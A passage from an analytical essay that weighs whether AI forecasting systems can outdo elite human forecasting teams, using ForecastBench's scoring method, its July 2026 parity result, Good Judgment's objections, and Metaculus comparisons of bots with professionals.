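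These fields differ so much that a limit found in one doesn't apply to another. Reeves could cite baseball and Alexander could cite films, but each would be picking the example that suits them. The share of error removed also doesn't show how close forecasts are to the limit. Baseball markets may be near it even though they remove only 4% of the error, while film markets, which remove 88%, may still be missing something important.

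The professionals' Brier score on the geopolitical questions was about 0.12, so nobody could improve on it by more than that. To learn how much of this error is avoidable, researchers could collect questions that come up repeatedly, such as whether a ceasefire will last another month, and measure how much the outcomes vary between cases that look alike. This method would tend to overstate the irreducible error, because a better forecaster may see differences between ceasefires that look alike to the researchers.

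## AI forecasters as a test of the human ceiling

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI forecasts of world events should stop improving at about the accuracy of the best human teams, or slightly above it. The AI Futures Project thinks AI can probably improve beyond that level but concedes that the gain may be small. In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the current trend would take AI well past the best human forecasters within a year, but he left open whether the trend would continue.

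Parity, meaning statistically indistinguishable AI and human scores, doesn't show whether elite forecasters are near the limit of accuracy. An AI that starts out worse than people and keeps improving must match them at some point, wherever the limit is. Suppose, with invented Brier scores on the 0–1 scale, that elite teams score 0.10 and successive AI systems score 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. The next two systems might score 0.095 and 0.093 if the limit is close, or 0.07 and 0.05 if it is not. The steady gains up to 0.10 would hint mildly at room for improvement, because progress usually slows before it reaches a limit, but a few noisy scores could easily hide such a slowdown.

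### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, the main contest between AI systems and superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from regularly published figures such as share prices, interest rates and temperatures. The other half are "market" questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes a question about whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

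The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly require looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do quickly. But the two types overlap. Good Judgment points to market questions about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns geopolitics, so an AI lead on temperatures or share prices would do little to test it.

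The people and the AI systems also answered different questions. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, while the newest AI systems have answered only later rounds. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. For a market question it calculates

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

using the market price on the day forecasts were due. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. For dataset questions, which have no such price, the institute estimates the difficulty statistically. It then converts the scores to an index on which higher is better:

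Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

On the index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. For market questions, C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool, which was about 0.077 in August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 gave them an index of 75.6, and the leading AI system's −0.0220 gave it 76.6.

C changes as new questions resolve, so the published index is a poor guide to progress. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the newer questions were harder for the market. Their forecasts were two years old, and their adjusted score had not changed. An AI system that improved over those months could have shown no gain on the index.

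The adjustment works only if beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on every set of questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the market when the market's forecast is uncertain, but calculated that the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their expected score by only 0.0006. A more serious worry is that markets may have become more accurate since 2024 because much more money has come into them. Beating a 2026 price by 0.02 would then take more skill than beating a 2024 price by the same amount, and the adjustment would understate how well AI was doing.

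### The July 2026 result

On 16 July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to assess their reasoning.

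Cassi's system was still slightly behind the superforecasters overall. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur by chance 41% of the time. The figures were 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. These results are weak evidence that the superforecasters were ahead, and the test cannot show that any system matched them.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. Its lead of one index point in August equals about 0.005 on the 0–1 Brier scale, and it is very uncertain because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. Given Dominus's margins of error for the two scores, the true difference could be anything from an AI lead of about 0.03, which would be hard to reconcile with a ceiling at the human level, to a superforecaster lead of about 0.02, which would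 mean that AI had not yet reached parity.

Harford later gave overall scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. He observes that ordinary people and ordinary models are much closer to guessing than to perfection, which is true on this index, but its formula uses a square root that exaggerates small errors. Measured by Brier score, ordinary people's error was about 45% lower than that of someone who always says 50%, and superforecasters' error was about 60% lower. These percentages don't measure how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

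The institute warned in its announcement that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable with time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Rankings had already shifted that spring. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only one still ranked above them by mid-April. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, which is harder to attribute to luck.

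The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and Alexander was still citing the July result on 19 November. No results from the new round appear to have come out by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which has a commercial stake in the answer, replied to the July announcement within days. It objected that AI systems that improve every few months were being compared with a human score that had not been updated since 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with many questions and little time. About eight people answered each question, whereas even a basic client job involves at least 16, who can update their forecasts and have colleagues assigned to challenge them.

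The lack of teams matters most, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about AI against teams. GJP's teams consistently beat people working alone, so a team of superforecasters would probably have done better than this median, though nobody knows by how much. An AI that only ties this median has not yet met their standard.

The complaint about updating is weaker. ForecastBench takes only one forecast on each market question, so the AI systems couldn't update either. A contest with daily updates would be closer to how superforecasters work, but it might favour AI, since software can check the news every hour.

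Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with it. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the exact price. Forecasters who copy the market will repeat its mistakes. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right.

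Seeing the market price certainly helps a weak model a lot. The institute runs its own test models with and without the price, and Dominus found that they typically scored 51.5 on the index without it, little better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models that saw it did slightly worse than if they had copied it. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

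Copying can't easily explain the score of Cassi's system, because copying even the latest market price would give an adjusted score of zero. Dominus calculates that a lead over the market as large as Cassi's would arise by luck only about 0.4% of the time, and again sees no need to correct for the number of entries, because the institute had already named Cassi. But the institute named Cassi because it had come top, so some of Cassi's lead is probably the luck that helps any winner of a large contest. The superforecasters' score doesn't have this bias, because they were the benchmark from the start.

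### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems, because professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring 2026 round. The round had 173 bots (automated AI forecasters) and 297 scored questions, on subjects from geopolitics to Tesla's deliveries. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

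Metaculus then compared the professionals' median forecasts on yes/no questions with those of a team of the ten best bots. It chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions both groups answered. A score of zero again means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
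| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 57% instead of 70%. At −1.25, it was only about 1% lower.

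Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, which means that two equally good teams would usually finish at least 0.26 points apart. It doesn't mean that the teams were 93.5% likely to be equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, which gives the rough interval in the table. A bot team that was really 5 points better or worse than the professionals could have produced this result.

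The bots gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, but only one point in the season after that. This slowdown is consistent with a ceiling at the human level, but also with continued progress at the earlier pace. The p-value for the latest change (0.784) implies a margin of error of about seven points, so the true gain could have been as large as eight, roughly what four months at the earlier pace would have brought. Scores had also worsened during the first half of 2025, so one season is weak evidence of a trend.

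The rankings of individuals suggest that the bots were still improving. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer only four did, and professionals held six of the top ten places. Metaculus warns that individual rankings involve more luck than the comparison between teams. Still, the spring analysis, published in September, made Good Judgment's July remark that the professionals had won every round "by a large margin" out of date.

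The bots' progress may also have been uneven. In spring, their team trailed by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric questions. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. If the pattern is real, the bots have been catching up partly on questions unlike the elections that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Alexander reported in November that experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

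People and bots compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, which has about 50 questions a season. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer contest still under way, a bot called Laertes led with 661 points, ahead of the forecaster Ben Shindel with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

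Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, but he is cautious about these standings and compares such contests to exhibition matches. Luck plays a large part over 50 questions. Partway through the summer, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

### When a plateau would point to a ceiling

AI caught up so quickly that its earlier deficit can't have been due to a ceiling. This is much weaker evidence about how far AI can go, because AI has come near parity only in the last two Metaculus rounds. A plateau in AI scores now would be good evidence for a ceiling only if it lasted while models kept improving at other demanding work. The evidence would be stronger if some of the stalled systems had never seen human forecasts or market prices.

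AI systems that imitate human forecasts would tend to stop improving near the human level. Developers can avoid this by training models on what happened, but outsiders often can't tell how a commercial system works.

Scores that depend on the market could also level off if AI systems come to set market prices. Subtracting the market's score would then remove much of the AI's own skill, and AI forecasts and market prices could both become more accurate while the measured gap between them stayed the same. Alexander met the founder of a startup whose AI had, by the founder's account, turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

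Those profits are not strong evidence against a ceiling either. Alexander attributes them partly to speed, since a bot can check hundreds of markets a week for bad prices while a person may need hours for one. A trader can make money that way without being more accurate than the best human on any single question.

The choice of questions can also hide progress. For half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a price of 97% is well calibrated, even perfect foresight would improve the average Brier score on such questions by only about 0.03. An AI that was much better than people on difficult questions could therefore have only a small overall lead.

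Some of Metaculus's own bots illustrate how scores can stop improving before they reach any ceiling. These bots all use the same instructions, which makes it easier to compare their underlying models. In spring 2026, bots using the same news service scored 8.5 with OpenAI's o3 and 8.6 with its later GPT-5.2, where higher is better. The margins of error were over three points, so GPT-5.2 may really have been better. Even if it wasn't, there was still room to improve, because specialised bots did better on the same questions and only one of Metaculus's bots finished in the top 20.

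The specialised bots' advantage came at least partly from better scaffolding, the software that directs a model's research and combines its answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. De Neufville expects further gains from simple fixes, since AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can.

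He also describes research that few human teams would attempt. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board, and for another, about the Pope's travels, it followed Vatican newsletters. If AI pulled ahead of elite teams mainly by reading more, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still be wrong, because it is about whether AI will outperform those teams, whatever the reason.

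Human forecasters are improving too, with AI's help. De Neufville notes that the best of them already use it to find information and check their analysis. If Metaculus's professionals do the same, they have much more than the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, and the bots could keep tying with them for years while both became more accurate. To detect this shared improvement, Metaculus would need to include some teams that don't use AI, or keep running an old bot unchanged for comparison.
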